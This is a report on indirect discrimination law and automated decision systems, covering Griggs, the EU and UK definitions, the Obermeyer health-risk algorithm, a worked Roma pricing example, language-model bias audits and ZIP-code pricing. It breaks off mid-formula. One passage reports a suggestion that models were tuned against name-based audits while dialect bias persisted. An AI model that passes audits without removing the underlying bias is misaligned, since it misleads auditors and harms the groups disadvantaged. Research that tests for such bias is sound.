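# Indirect discrimination by automated decision systems: effects, intent and the example of ethnic price differences

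## Direct and indirect discrimination

In equality law, indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or practice does not mention ethnicity, sex or a similar trait but leaves one ethnic group or one sex worse off than others without a good enough reason. Direct discrimination, the more familiar wrong, is treating a person worse because of the trait itself. The concept of indirect discrimination grew out of American employment law in the early 1970s, and every member state of the European Union must now include it in its national law. It has drawn new attention because companies and public bodies use computer systems to decide who gets a loan, what a driver pays for insurance or which price a web shop shows a visitor. Such a system may result in one ethnic group paying more even if it never receives customers' ethnicity as an input and the people who built it meant no group any harm.

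An automated decision is a computer output that determines how an organisation treats somebody, such as a price, a credit limit or a refusal. Sometimes no human looks at the output, and sometimes a person, such as a bank employee, reads it and then decides. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, considers many of the discrimination risks similar in both situations, since people tend to follow a computer's advice and often lack the time or skill to question it. However, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection statute, covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this broadly. A credit score can count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly on" it, as Zuiderveen Borgesius,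 Baranowska and colleagues (2024) report in *Non-discrimination law in Europe*. The definitions in discrimination law contain no such threshold and apply to a practice whether the decisions come from a clerk, a rulebook or a machine-learning model.

Discrimination law forbids certain unequal treatment linked to a protected characteristic, meaning a trait on the law's list. It does not forbid other unequal treatment, so a hospital may turn away a would-be surgeon who has no medical degree. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. The EU's directives (laws that each member state must write into its own statutes) cover six characteristics in employment, but only sex and racial or ethnic origin for goods and services. The definitions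 also differ, since "race" in the UK Act includes nationality, which the EU's rules on racial discrimination leave out.

### The statutory definitions

The main EU law on ethnic discrimination is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually known as the Racial Equality Directive. It applies to the public and private sectors and covers employment, education, healthcare, social security, and the supply, and therefore the pricing, of goods and services available to the public, including housing.

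Under article 2(2)(a), direct discrimination occurs when one person gets less favourable treatment than another gets, has had or would get in a comparable situation, "on grounds of racial or ethnic origin". A firm that announces it will not recruit people of a certain ethnicity is the plain case. Article 2(2)(b) defines indirect discrimination, and lawyers usually split the definition into three elements:

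1. There is "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice", for instance a rule that sets prices by postcode.
2. The practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin "at a particular disadvantage compared with other persons".
3. The practice has no objective justification. It has one if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary.

None of the three elements depends on what the defendant intended or knew. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues stress in their primer for computer scientists that an organisation is still responsible even if it can prove it did not know its system disadvantaged a group.

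American lawyers use the terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" for roughly what Europeans call direct and indirect discrimination. The rest of this report uses the European terms, except when it discusses US law.

### *Griggs v. Duke Power*

The idea of judging a neutral rule by its effects goes back to the US Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating plant, the Dan River Steam Station, in Draper, North Carolina. When the case began, 14 of the plant's 95 employees were Black, and 13 of those 14 took the case to the Supreme Court. Until July 1965 the company discriminated openly, employing Black workers only in Labor, one of the plant's five departments, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four.

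In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma from anyone starting in a department other than Labor, and from anyone moving from Coal Handling to the three "inside" departments (Operations, Maintenance, and Laboratory and Test). Black workers could not leave Labor, so at first the rule distinguished only among white workers. In 1965 the company dropped the racial restriction and made the diploma a condition for leaving Labor.

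On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal ban on discrimination in employment, took effect, Duke Power began to require new recruits to every department except Labor to have satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests as well as a diploma. From September, existing employees without a diploma could move to an inside job if they passed both the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test and the Wonderlic Personnel Test, supposedly a measure of general intelligence. The pass mark was near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

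These requirements applied to white and Black workers alike but excluded a far larger share of the Black workers. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates passed a battery of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett, compared with 6% of Black candidates. The Court attributed the gap to the inferior education that Black people in the state had long received in segregated schools. It accepted figures for the wider population, and its opinion gives no pass rates for the plant itself, where the fourteen Black employees would have been a very small sample.

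The company had won on this point in the lower courts. The Court of Appeals held that the employer's intent should decide the matter and found no discriminatory purpose behind either requirement. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment without a dissent. It did not dispute the finding on intent, and even mentioned, as a sign of good faith, that Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back for high school training. But it held that under Title VII, the consequences of employment practices matter, not simply the motivation. The statute therefore prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

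The Court replaced the test of intent with one of business necessity. An employer may keep a requirement that excludes Black workers only if the employer proves that it relates to job performance. Duke Power could not prove this. It had adopted the diploma requirement and the tests without any meaningful study of whether they predicted good work. A vice president testified that the company had thought they would improve the overall quality of the workforce. But white employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily, and between July 1965 and November 1966, white employees without a diploma were promoted nearly in proportion to their share of the white workforce.

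Duke Power also relied on a provision of Title VII that expressly allows an employer to use a "professionally developed ability test", provided the test is not designed, intended or used to discriminate. The Court accepted the Commission's reading, which it found the Senate debates supported, that the provision protects only job-related tests. It added that Title VII guarantees nobody a job and does not require employers to prefer a less qualified candidate because of minority origin. The Court left open whether an employer with a genuine business need could test people for a job they might later be promoted to.

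It is unclear how far this reasoning applies to companies without Duke Power's past. The Court framed the issue around an employer with a long record of preferring white workers, and it condemned practices that "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination. A pricing model that a company with a clean record built last year is a different case. But the rule on business necessity does not depend on the employer's history, and that rule is the part of the opinion that lasted. Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* notes in its introduction to the opinion that the name "disparate impact" came only later. Congress wrote the prohibition into statute in 1991.

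Looking at effects also spared the Supreme Court from having to establish intent. The company introduced its tests on the very day a ban on discrimination took effect, which invites suspicion, but the court did not need to work out what the company's managers were thinking.

### The concept in Europe

European judges reached a similar idea soon after *Griggs*, at first in disputes over nationality. In *Sotgiu v. Deutsche Bundespost* (1974), the Court of Justice held that the rules on equal treatment forbid covert as well as open discrimination, if criteria other than nationality "lead in fact to the same result". (The passage is quoted from a later human rights judgment on BAILII, an online archive of case law.) Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), relying on the legal scholars Sandra Fredman and Christa Tobler, writes in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination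 law* that American law was one influence on later European law.

Under a 1997 EU directive on the burden of proof in sex discrimination cases, the test was whether a neutral practice disadvantaged "a substantially higher proportion of the members of one sex", which seemed to call for counting people. The Racial Equality Directive dropped the reference to a proportion, and its test is whether a practice "would put" a group at a particular disadvantage. This definition does not require statistics, though the preamble says that national law may let claimants prove indirect discrimination by any means, including statistics. Brightmine's *EU Race Discrimination Directive*, a commentary on the approved text, found the final definitions closer than the draft to the 1997 directive and to existing British law, though not identical to either.

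Britain's present rule is section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*. It says that A discriminates against B by applying a "provision, criterion or practice" to B when four things are true:

- A also applies it, or would apply it, to people who do not share B's protected characteristic.
- It puts people who do share the characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
- It puts B at that disadvantage, or would do so.
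- A cannot show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* describe indirect discrimination as a policy that applies in the same way to everybody but particularly disadvantages people with a protected characteristic.

For a long time, only members of the disadvantaged group could claim under section 19. Since January 2024, section 19A has also protected people who lack the characteristic but suffer substantively the same disadvantage from the same practice. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken a similar view in 2015, in a Bulgarian case about electricity meters. For example, if a postcode pricing rule disadvantages Black customers, a white neighbour who pays the same higher price may now have a claim under section 19A.

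The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate system from the EU's, with 46 member states and its own court in Strasbourg. Article 14 bans discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race or colour, and its list is open-ended because it ends with "other status". In other respects, Article 14 is narrower than the EU's rules. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) explains that the article has no independent existence and protects people only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, such as the right to education. Complaints to the court must also be against a state, so somebody with a grievance against an insurer would have to argue that the state had failed to protect them from it.

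The leading European Court of Human Rights judgment on ethnicity is *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, brought by 18 Roma children over schooling in Ostrava. In 1999, Roma children there were 27 times more likely than other children to be in special schools for the mentally disabled, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Litigation Briefing* (2009). Schools relied on psychological tests and parental consent. The Czech government had conceded in a 1999 report that the tests suited the majority population and took no account of Roma children's particular circumstances. On 13 November 2007, the court's Grand Chamber found by 13 votes to 4 that the Czech Republic had breached Article 14 together with the right to education, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Major Conclusions from the D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic Judgment* (2007). ESCR-Net's *Case of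 DH and Others v. The Czech Republic* describes the finding as indirect discrimination.

The case clearly resembles *Griggs*, since in both a test that looked neutral put a minority in a worse position. But a ratio of 27 to 1 leaves little doubt that a disadvantage exists. A claimant who can show only that one group pays a few per cent more will have a harder time proving this.

In *Biao v. Denmark* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights said that a neutral measure may discriminate through its "disproportionately prejudicial effects", and that this "does not necessarily require a discriminatory intent". Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes the judgment in his Council of Europe study.

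### When a defendant can justify the practice

For a company, the most important difference between the two kinds of discrimination is the defence available. A defendant can hardly ever justify direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. The Racial Equality Directive lets member states make an exception for genuine occupational requirements, and its preamble confines this to "very limited circumstances". The exception concerns jobs. Nothing comparable exists for selling things, so a shop or an insurer that sets a price by ethnic origin cannot defend itself by showing that the price is profitable or statistically sound. The *Equality Act 2010* is about as strict: age is the only characteristic for which it offers a general defence to direct discrimination. (Strasbourg draws the line less sharply and asks in either case whether a difference in treatment has an objective and reasonable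 justification.)

The definition of indirect discrimination includes a defence. A practice that disadvantages an ethnic group is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and passes a test of proportionality. A defence of this kind is probably unavoidable. Income, education, age and place of residence all vary between ethnic groups, so almost any rule that takes account of them will leave some group worse off on average, and a ban with no defence would outlaw a large part of ordinary business.

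A Dutch case from 2014 shows how much can depend on whether discrimination is direct or indirect. The insurer Dazure set its life insurance premiums partly by postcode, as a stand-in for income, because people on low incomes die earlier on average. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, the Dutch equality body accepted that the practice was neutral on its face and that it led, on average, to higher premiums for people with an immigrant background. It then took advice from two academic experts, found the practice objectively justified, and allowed it. If Dazure had asked its customers for their ethnic origin and based premiums on the answer, that would have been direct discrimination, which statistics on life expectancy could not have justified.

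## How neutral criteria disadvantage an ethnic group

Dazure's premiums disadvantaged people with an immigrant background because postcode and background were correlated. Such a correlation is the simplest way for a neutral criterion to disadvantage an ethnic group, but there are others. Barocas and Selbst (2014) give the best-known account of these mechanisms in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016. They describe the resulting discrimination as "almost always an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use".

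To build a machine-learning model, a computer searches records of past cases (the training data) for features that correlate with an outcome (the target variable), such as failing to repay a loan. These correlations make up the model, which a company then applies to new customers. People choose the target variable, the training data and the features, and a poor choice of any of them can leave one ethnic group worse off.

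A company could also deliberately choose features to disguise prejudice. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Barocas and Selbst (2015) thought this less pressing than accidental discrimination, because most employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such a costly disguise.

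### Proxies

A proxy is an input that correlates with a protected characteristic. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank whose loan records for the last twenty years don't mention skin colour. Using a computer, the bank finds that borrowers from one postcode often defaulted, and it stops lending there. If most people in that postcode belong to one ethnic group, the refusals mostly affect that group, including members who would have repaid.

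Proxies are hard to deal with because their correlation with default may be real. Barocas and Selbst told the Commission about Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. Evolv knew that distance could also be closely correlated with race, because American neighbourhoods are segregated, and stopped using it, but other companies did not. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong an input's correlation with ethnicity must be before it becomes worrying, or how useful the input must be to justify keeping it.

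The quality a company cares about, such as how productive an applicant will be, is difficult to check in each person, so companies use stand-ins for it. In *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*, a study for Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, Orwat points out that machine learning lets them replace one or two stand-ins with many variables. Together these can reveal a lot about ethnicity, even though each may reveal very little.

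Suppose 10% of a shop's customers belong to a minority, and three details (say a phone model, a browser setting and a usual shopping hour) are each three times as common among them as among other customers. A customer with one of these details has a 25% chance of belonging to the minority. A customer with all three has a 75% chance, if the details are independent within each group. The odds start at 1 to 9 and triple with each detail, to 3 to 9, 9 to 9 and 27 to 9. Five such details would bring the probability to 96%. In practice the details are correlated, so the probability rises more slowly.

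Computer scientists speak of "redundant encodings" when other data already indicate a person's membership of a group. In an early demonstration in 2009, Jernigan and Mistree predicted Facebook users' sexual orientation from the share of their friends who identified as gay men.

Several recent experiments have measured how well ethnicity can be inferred from a job application without a name. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, volunteering, hobbies and other activities typical of one of four ethnic groups. Language models (systems such as ChatGPT that process and produce text) then guessed the applicant's ethnicity, scoring between 0.925 and 0.997 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

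Most of this came from the languages, which an employer could delete. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) therefore listed only English on all 620 of their Australian résumés and put the hints into a passage about community work and interests. The models still named the intended group 76% of the time. They were always right when the hints were explicit, but with faint hints the rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. By contrast, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found only weak traces of ethnicity in anonymised German résumés that language models had written for applicants with German and Turkish backgrounds. The strength of these proxies seems to vary greatly between kinds of text. Because Tan's and Chen's teams planted the hints themselves, their figures don't show how often real résumés contain them.

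A system that can infer somebody's ethnicity does not necessarily treat them differently because of it. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, the suitability scores of minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. However, Tan and colleagues found that models favoured résumés that suggested the applicant was a Chinese or Caucasian man. In a conventional pricing or credit model, a proxy affects the result when it helps to predict the target variable, so its effect depends heavily on what the target is.

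### A target that measures the wrong thing

An employer who wants a computer to find "good" employees must first define "good" in measurable terms, such as sales or punctuality. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that chooses punctuality in a city where people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work. Traffic and train delays make them late more often, so the system ranks them lower even if they do the job better than their colleagues.

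The best-documented real case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) analysed a commercial system that hospitals used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nurses and appointments. American health systems were then applying such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The software calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims in the previous year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but the developers had specifically excluded race.

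Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so at the same score Black patients were considerably sicker. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function.

The disparity came from the choice of target variable. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so predicted costs understated their health needs relative to those of White patients. All of these patients had insurance,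 so the researchers looked for other reasons for the lower spending and mention transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

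They also trained models of their own on the same data, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The second model captured less of the spending, as its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost model.

Doctors reviewed the scores before patients entered the programme, but this made little difference to the share of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

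The study covered one hospital, but the choice of target was standard in the industry, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies made it too. The researchers call it reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Probably nobody involved wanted Black patients to get less care.

### Records of past discrimination, and thin records

Sometimes the target is a past human decision. In the 1980s, a British medical school wrote a program to sort its many applications, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The people who made those earlier decisions had been biased against women and applicants with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias. The *British Medical Journal* commented that the program "was not introducing new bias", as Zuiderveen Borgesius reports.

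Performance ratings can cause the same problem less visibly. If managers have underrated employees of one ethnic group for years, those employees look worse in the records, and the computer has no other data to check the ratings against.

The selection of cases can also be skewed. If the police patrol a neighbourhood with many immigrants more heavily than others, although its crime rate is average, they will record more crime there. A system that predicts crime from these records will then send more officers to the same streets, where they will record still more. Missing records can also do harm. In Boston, drivers used a smartphone app called Street Bump to report the state of the roads. Poorer people were less likely to own smartphones, so their streets could be missing from the data and get fewer repairs. The city knew this and tried to correct for it.

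Even a fair sample contains few members of a small group. If a minority makes up 3% of a lender's past customers, a model built to make as few mistakes as possible will mostly fit the other 97%. If it misjudges 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, its overall error rate is 10.6%, and a manager who looks only at that number will hardly notice the problem. The features that predict success may also differ between groups, and the model will mostly pick up those that work for the majority.

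More detailed information might help, but it costs money. Barocas and Selbst mention employers who rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's university, which is free to look up but reveals little about skill. Some protected groups graduate from famous universities less often, so employers overlook more of their good candidates. Errors caused by a lack of detail can also favor the minority. A lender may charge some minority members too little, so the errors could raise or lower the group's average price.

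### Pricing for profit: a shop with two areas

A disparity can arise even if the target is exactly what the company wants and its data are accurate and complete. Consider an online shop that charges different customers different prices for the same product (price differentiation). The shop knows only which of two areas a visitor comes from. Each unit costs the shop €4. It has tested various prices and recorded how many visitors buy at each. People in area A will pay more, perhaps because there are few other shops nearby.

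| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Roma among them | 700 | 300 |
| Share who buy at price p | (20 − p)/20 | (16 − p)/16 |
| Most profitable price | €12 | €10 |
| Share who buy at that price | 40% | 37.5% |

The shop earns p − 4 on each sale, so its average profit per visitor in area A is (p − 4)(20 − p)/20. The numerator expands to −p² + 24p − 80. At a higher price the shop earns more per sale, but fewer people buy. Profit is highest where the numerator's slope, −2p + 24, is zero, which is at a price of €12. In area B the average profit per visitor is (p − 4)(16 − p)/16, the numerator's slope is −2p + 20, and the best price is €10.

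Of the 1,000 Roma visitors, 700 see €12 and 300 see €10, an average of €11.40. Of the 9,000 other visitors, 300 see €12 and 8,700 see €10, an average of €10.07. The shop therefore offers Roma a price that averages €1.33, or about 13%, higher, although it does not know anyone's ethnicity. If Roma and other people in the same area are equally likely to buy, the average prices for actual buyers are close to those for visitors, at €11.43 for Roma and €10.07 for others.

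Within each area everybody sees the same price. The whole gap arises because 70% of the Roma visitors come from area A, compared with 3.3% of the others. Multiplying the difference between these shares by the €2 difference in price gives a gap of €1.33. If Roma made up 10% of the visitors in both areas, the shop would still charge the same two prices, but there would be no gap. The shop's managers can't tell which situation they are in, since their sales figures would look the same in both.

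Zuiderveen Borgesius suspects that price tests of this kind explain why an American tutoring company charged more in neighbourhoods with many Asian residents.

### Why deleting the ethnicity column is not enough

Keeping ethnicity out of the data, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness", does not necessarily prevent this disadvantage. The shop in the two-area example already sets its prices without data on ethnicity. Adding that data would not change the prices, as long as Roma and other people in the same area respond to prices in the same way. The hospital software also did not use race, and neither did the models that Obermeyer's team built for comparison.

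Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of software that advises judges on parole. Its developers could remove ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number may reflect biased policing. Most data have a similar flaw, so the developers must either discard nearly all of it or keep biased data.

Deleting ethnicity from the data does help in some cases, but usually only in part. Suppose a lender operates in the same two areas, and its clerks used to approve 80% of other applicants but only 40% of Roma, wherever they lived. A model that includes ethnicity would reproduce this gap of 40 percentage points. If the lender removes ethnicity and leaves only the area, the model can only learn each area's average approval rate, which is 52% in A and about 79% in B. The average score is then 60% for Roma and 78% for everybody else, a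 gap of 18 points. However, the score of the 300 people in area A who are not Roma drops from 80% to 52%, because the model now gives everyone in the area the same score.

If the lender adds more details about each applicant, the gap will tend to grow again, because the details together identify the Roma applicants more precisely. Deleting the most obvious proxies doesn't solve this either. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that when ethnicity helps to predict the target, a system without the intuitive proxies will find less intuitive ones. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, also thinks that blocking information about protected groups will rarely protect them.

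Deleting ethnicity from the data also makes a disparity harder to find. Anyone who knows which visitors are Roma can easily calculate the figures of €11.40 and €10.07, but the shop doesn't know. Obermeyer's team could compare Black and White patients only because the hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race. Cofone calls it a paradox that a company must ignore a protected characteristic to avoid direct discrimination but take it into account to avoid indirect discrimination.

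Barocas and Selbst are pessimistic about technical solutions because an input that reveals ethnicity often has legitimate uses too, and removing it makes every decision less accurate. The hospital case suggests that their pessimism is sometimes excessive, since the better solution there was to predict illness instead of cost, which didn't require removing any inputs.

### Language models and neutral text

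Unawareness is even harder to achieve with a language model. A company can give the model a whole application letter and ask for a decision, so there is no ethnicity column to delete. Since 2025 many researchers have tested whether these models decide differently when a text only hints at ethnicity.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, used real mortgage applications that lenders in five US states had refused in 2023. They had four small, freely downloadable models approve or deny two versions of each application, for a total of 8,373 pairs. One version gave the original neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other gave a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's income, debts and loan were identical in both versions.

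Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version of an application significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where one model denied 54.7% of applications with a Hispanic neighbourhood and 34.0% of the same applications with a White one. The fourth model denied the two versions at almost the same rate. But when it denied both, it usually listed more reasons for the minority version, which would give the applicant more to fix before reapplying. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gap, and some anti-bias instructions widened it.

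The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which is a weakness in the design. This percentage is a much stronger hint of ethnicity than a street address, and a lender could hardly call it a neutral criterion. The paired neighbourhoods also had close but not identical incomes, which may explain a little of the difference.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 15 short self-introductions with the same content in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. He then asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about the writers. On average, the models labeled the writer hireable 30.5 percentage points less often for the dialect version, and the gap had the same direction in all 19. When the question was whether the tone was professional,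 the gap was 77 points. The study used few texts and measured labels rather than hiring decisions, but *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found a similar pattern in ten models, which linked this dialect and a Nigerian vernacular to more negative adjectives relevant to housing.

Törnberg found the reverse with names. On average, the same 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points, and rated people with Arab names 7.6 points more hireable than those with White names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the name. The only model from 2023 favoured White names by 2.12 points, while every later model showed either no clear gap or a preference for Black names.

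Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, again varying the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The effect of a candidate's position in the list was about as large as any demographic effect they measured. They warn that a name is a weak cue, and that their ranking test for lending was too coarse to rule out a small penalty.

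Törnberg suggests that developers have trained their models against the bias that auditors most often look for. Swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha" is an easy test, while dialect is harder to check. If he is right, a company that tests its system only with names could wrongly conclude that the system is unbiased.

Names can affect even tasks that don't seem to involve judging a person. *MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents that process mortgage applications, including on how well they recognise bank transfers from abroad. Seven models labelled a transfer as foreign in 15.7% of cases when the name on it was English, and in 74.0% when it was not. If a lender relied on such models and asked for extra documents whenever money came from abroad, applicants who receive money from relatives with Arabic or Hindi names would have to supply those documents more often, even if the relatives live in the same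 town.

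## Prices set by what customers will pay

The shop with two areas charged Roma more because it looked for the most profitable price in each area. This is willingness-to-pay pricing, in which a company sets different prices based on how much it expects customers to accept. It is hard to find out whether real companies disadvantage ethnic groups in this way, because most shops don't record their customers' ethnicity and few outsiders can see what each customer pays. Researchers have therefore mostly collected prices by place and compared them with census data, and the clearest finding is more than ten years old.

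### The Princeton Review, 2015

The Princeton Review is an American company that prepares school students for the SAT, a university entrance test. In 2015 its website asked visitors for their ZIP code (the US postcode) before showing a price for online tutoring. Christian Haigh, a Harvard undergraduate, discovered that the price depended on the ZIP code. He and three fellow students found that higher prices were associated with higher incomes.

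Journalists at the news organisation ProPublica improved the students' program and also looked at ethnicity. *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, by Larson, Mattu and Angwin, describes how they downloaded the prices for every ZIP code in July and August 2015. The most expensive package cost $6,600, $7,200, $7,800 or $8,400, depending on the ZIP code. The journalists matched the downloaded prices with census figures on race, income and education for areas that roughly correspond to ZIP codes. They used 26,892 of the 33,144 areas and left out the rest because of missing data or large sampling errors.

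Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to live where the company quoted one of the higher prices. They made up 4.9% of the US population but more than 8% of the population in the higher-priced areas, according to ProPublica's news report.

People in areas with a median household income above $73,632 were 2.05 times as likely as others to get a higher price, so Larson and colleagues tested whether Asians faced higher prices simply because they lived in richer areas. They divided the areas at the national median income of $53,046 and found that Asians were 2.2 times as likely as non-Asians to get a higher price in the poorer areas and 1.4 times as likely in the richer ones. Residents of one ZIP code in Flushing, in the New York borough of Queens, saw the top price of $8,400, although the area was 70.5% Asian and had a median income of only $41,884, while affluent neighbourhoods in Dallas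 got the lowest price.

Geography may explain more than income. The company charged $8,400 throughout the New York City area, including Long Island, and $7,200 in much of California. Many Asian Americans live in both places. Larson and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated their analysis without New York, but they report no such check for California. ProPublica's follow-up, *When Algorithms Decide What You Pay*, compared two Texan ZIP codes with similar incomes. The one in Houston had a relatively large Asian population and a price of $7,200, while the one in Dallas had almost no Asian residents and a price of $6,600. Even rich parts of Dallas got the lowest price, so the gap probably reflects a difference in pricing between the two cities and has little to do with the neighbourhoods.

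The disparity would remain even if it had a regional explanation, because people in the expensive zones would still see the higher price. A price zone, like a postcode, is an apparently neutral criterion. The regional explanation matters more for whether the company had a good reason for the price difference.

The Princeton Review told ProPublica that its prices reflected its own costs and the competition in each local market. It said that tutors taught one to one, in person or online, and typically lived in the same area as their students, so its prices followed the local price of tutors. It called the differences in impact incidental and said that the expensive areas also had disproportionate numbers of journalists, Democratic voters and people who work in finance.

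Only part of this answer concerns willingness to pay. If tutors in New York earn more, the company has higher costs there, whereas weak competition affects what customers will pay, because those with few alternatives will accept a higher price. Without the company's figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the $1,800 range came from each. Zuiderveen Borgesius suspects that price tests produced the pattern, which is possible but unproven. Some of the price zones covered several states, which looks more like an ordinary regional price list than a system that adjusts prices to small groups of customers.

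The figure of 1.8 compares probabilities rather than prices, so it can go with a fairly modest difference in the average price. Suppose 30% of non-Asians, and therefore 54% of Asians, lived in higher-priced areas, and people living elsewhere saw a price of $6,600. If all the higher-priced areas had charged $7,200, Asians would have seen an average price of $6,924 and others $6,780, a gap of about 2%. If they had all charged $8,400, the gap would have been about 6%.

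### What data about areas can show

The Princeton Review quoted the same price to everyone who entered the same ZIP code, so census data are enough to work out which price the residents of each area would have seen. The data don't show who visited the website or bought the course. Families who consider spending $6,600 on tutoring are an unusual group, and the ratio among them could have been higher or lower than 1.8.

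Area data are much weaker when prices vary within an area. If half of the customers in each of two districts belong to a minority, and a company charges minority customers €105 and everybody else €95, the average price is €100 in both districts. A researcher who compares the districts will find no price difference.

Census data can also lead a researcher to overstate a minority's disadvantage. If 80% of a district's residents belong to a minority, but most of the people who buy taxi rides there are visiting a stadium, high fares in that district fall mainly on the visitors. A researcher who relies on the census would still count those fares as a disadvantage for the minority.

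### Staples, 2012

Three years before the Princeton Review study, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the office supplies retailer Staples varied its online prices by ZIP code. According to ProPublica's 2015 report, Staples seemed to take into account how far a visitor was from a rival's store, and as a result people in lower-income ZIP codes tended to see the higher prices. ProPublica's account of the case does not compare ethnic groups. Income and ethnicity are correlated in the United States, but that is not enough to conclude that a particular ethnic group paid more at Staples.

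The case is still useful because its pattern was the opposite of the Princeton Review's, where richer areas were more likely to get a higher price. Willingness to pay depends on more than wealth. Someone on a low income with no other shop nearby may accept a price that a richer person with three shops to choose from would refuse. A group's average income is therefore a poor guide to whether this kind of pricing will help or harm it.

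Companies can also influence what people spend without changing any price. In 2014, according to ProPublica, researchers at Northeastern University found that websites including Home Depot, Orbitz and Travelocity steered some users towards more expensive products. Here too, ProPublica mentions no comparison between ethnic groups.

### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Uber and Lyft calculate a fare from the length and duration of the trip, and raise it when there are too few drivers to meet demand ("surge pricing"). A surge applies to a place and a time, so it doesn't require a prediction about the individual passenger, but it does depend on what passengers there will pay.

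Chicago requires the companies to publish data on every trip, which made the first large study of these fares possible. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2020) started with about 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019. Removing shared rides and incomplete records left about 68 million. The study then compared the average fare per mile for each of 1,159 census tracts (areas of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people) with the make-up of the tract's population.

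Their measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They first split the tracts at a threshold, such as 20% non-white residents, and calculated

*d* = (average fare per mile below the threshold − average fare per mile above it) / standard deviation.

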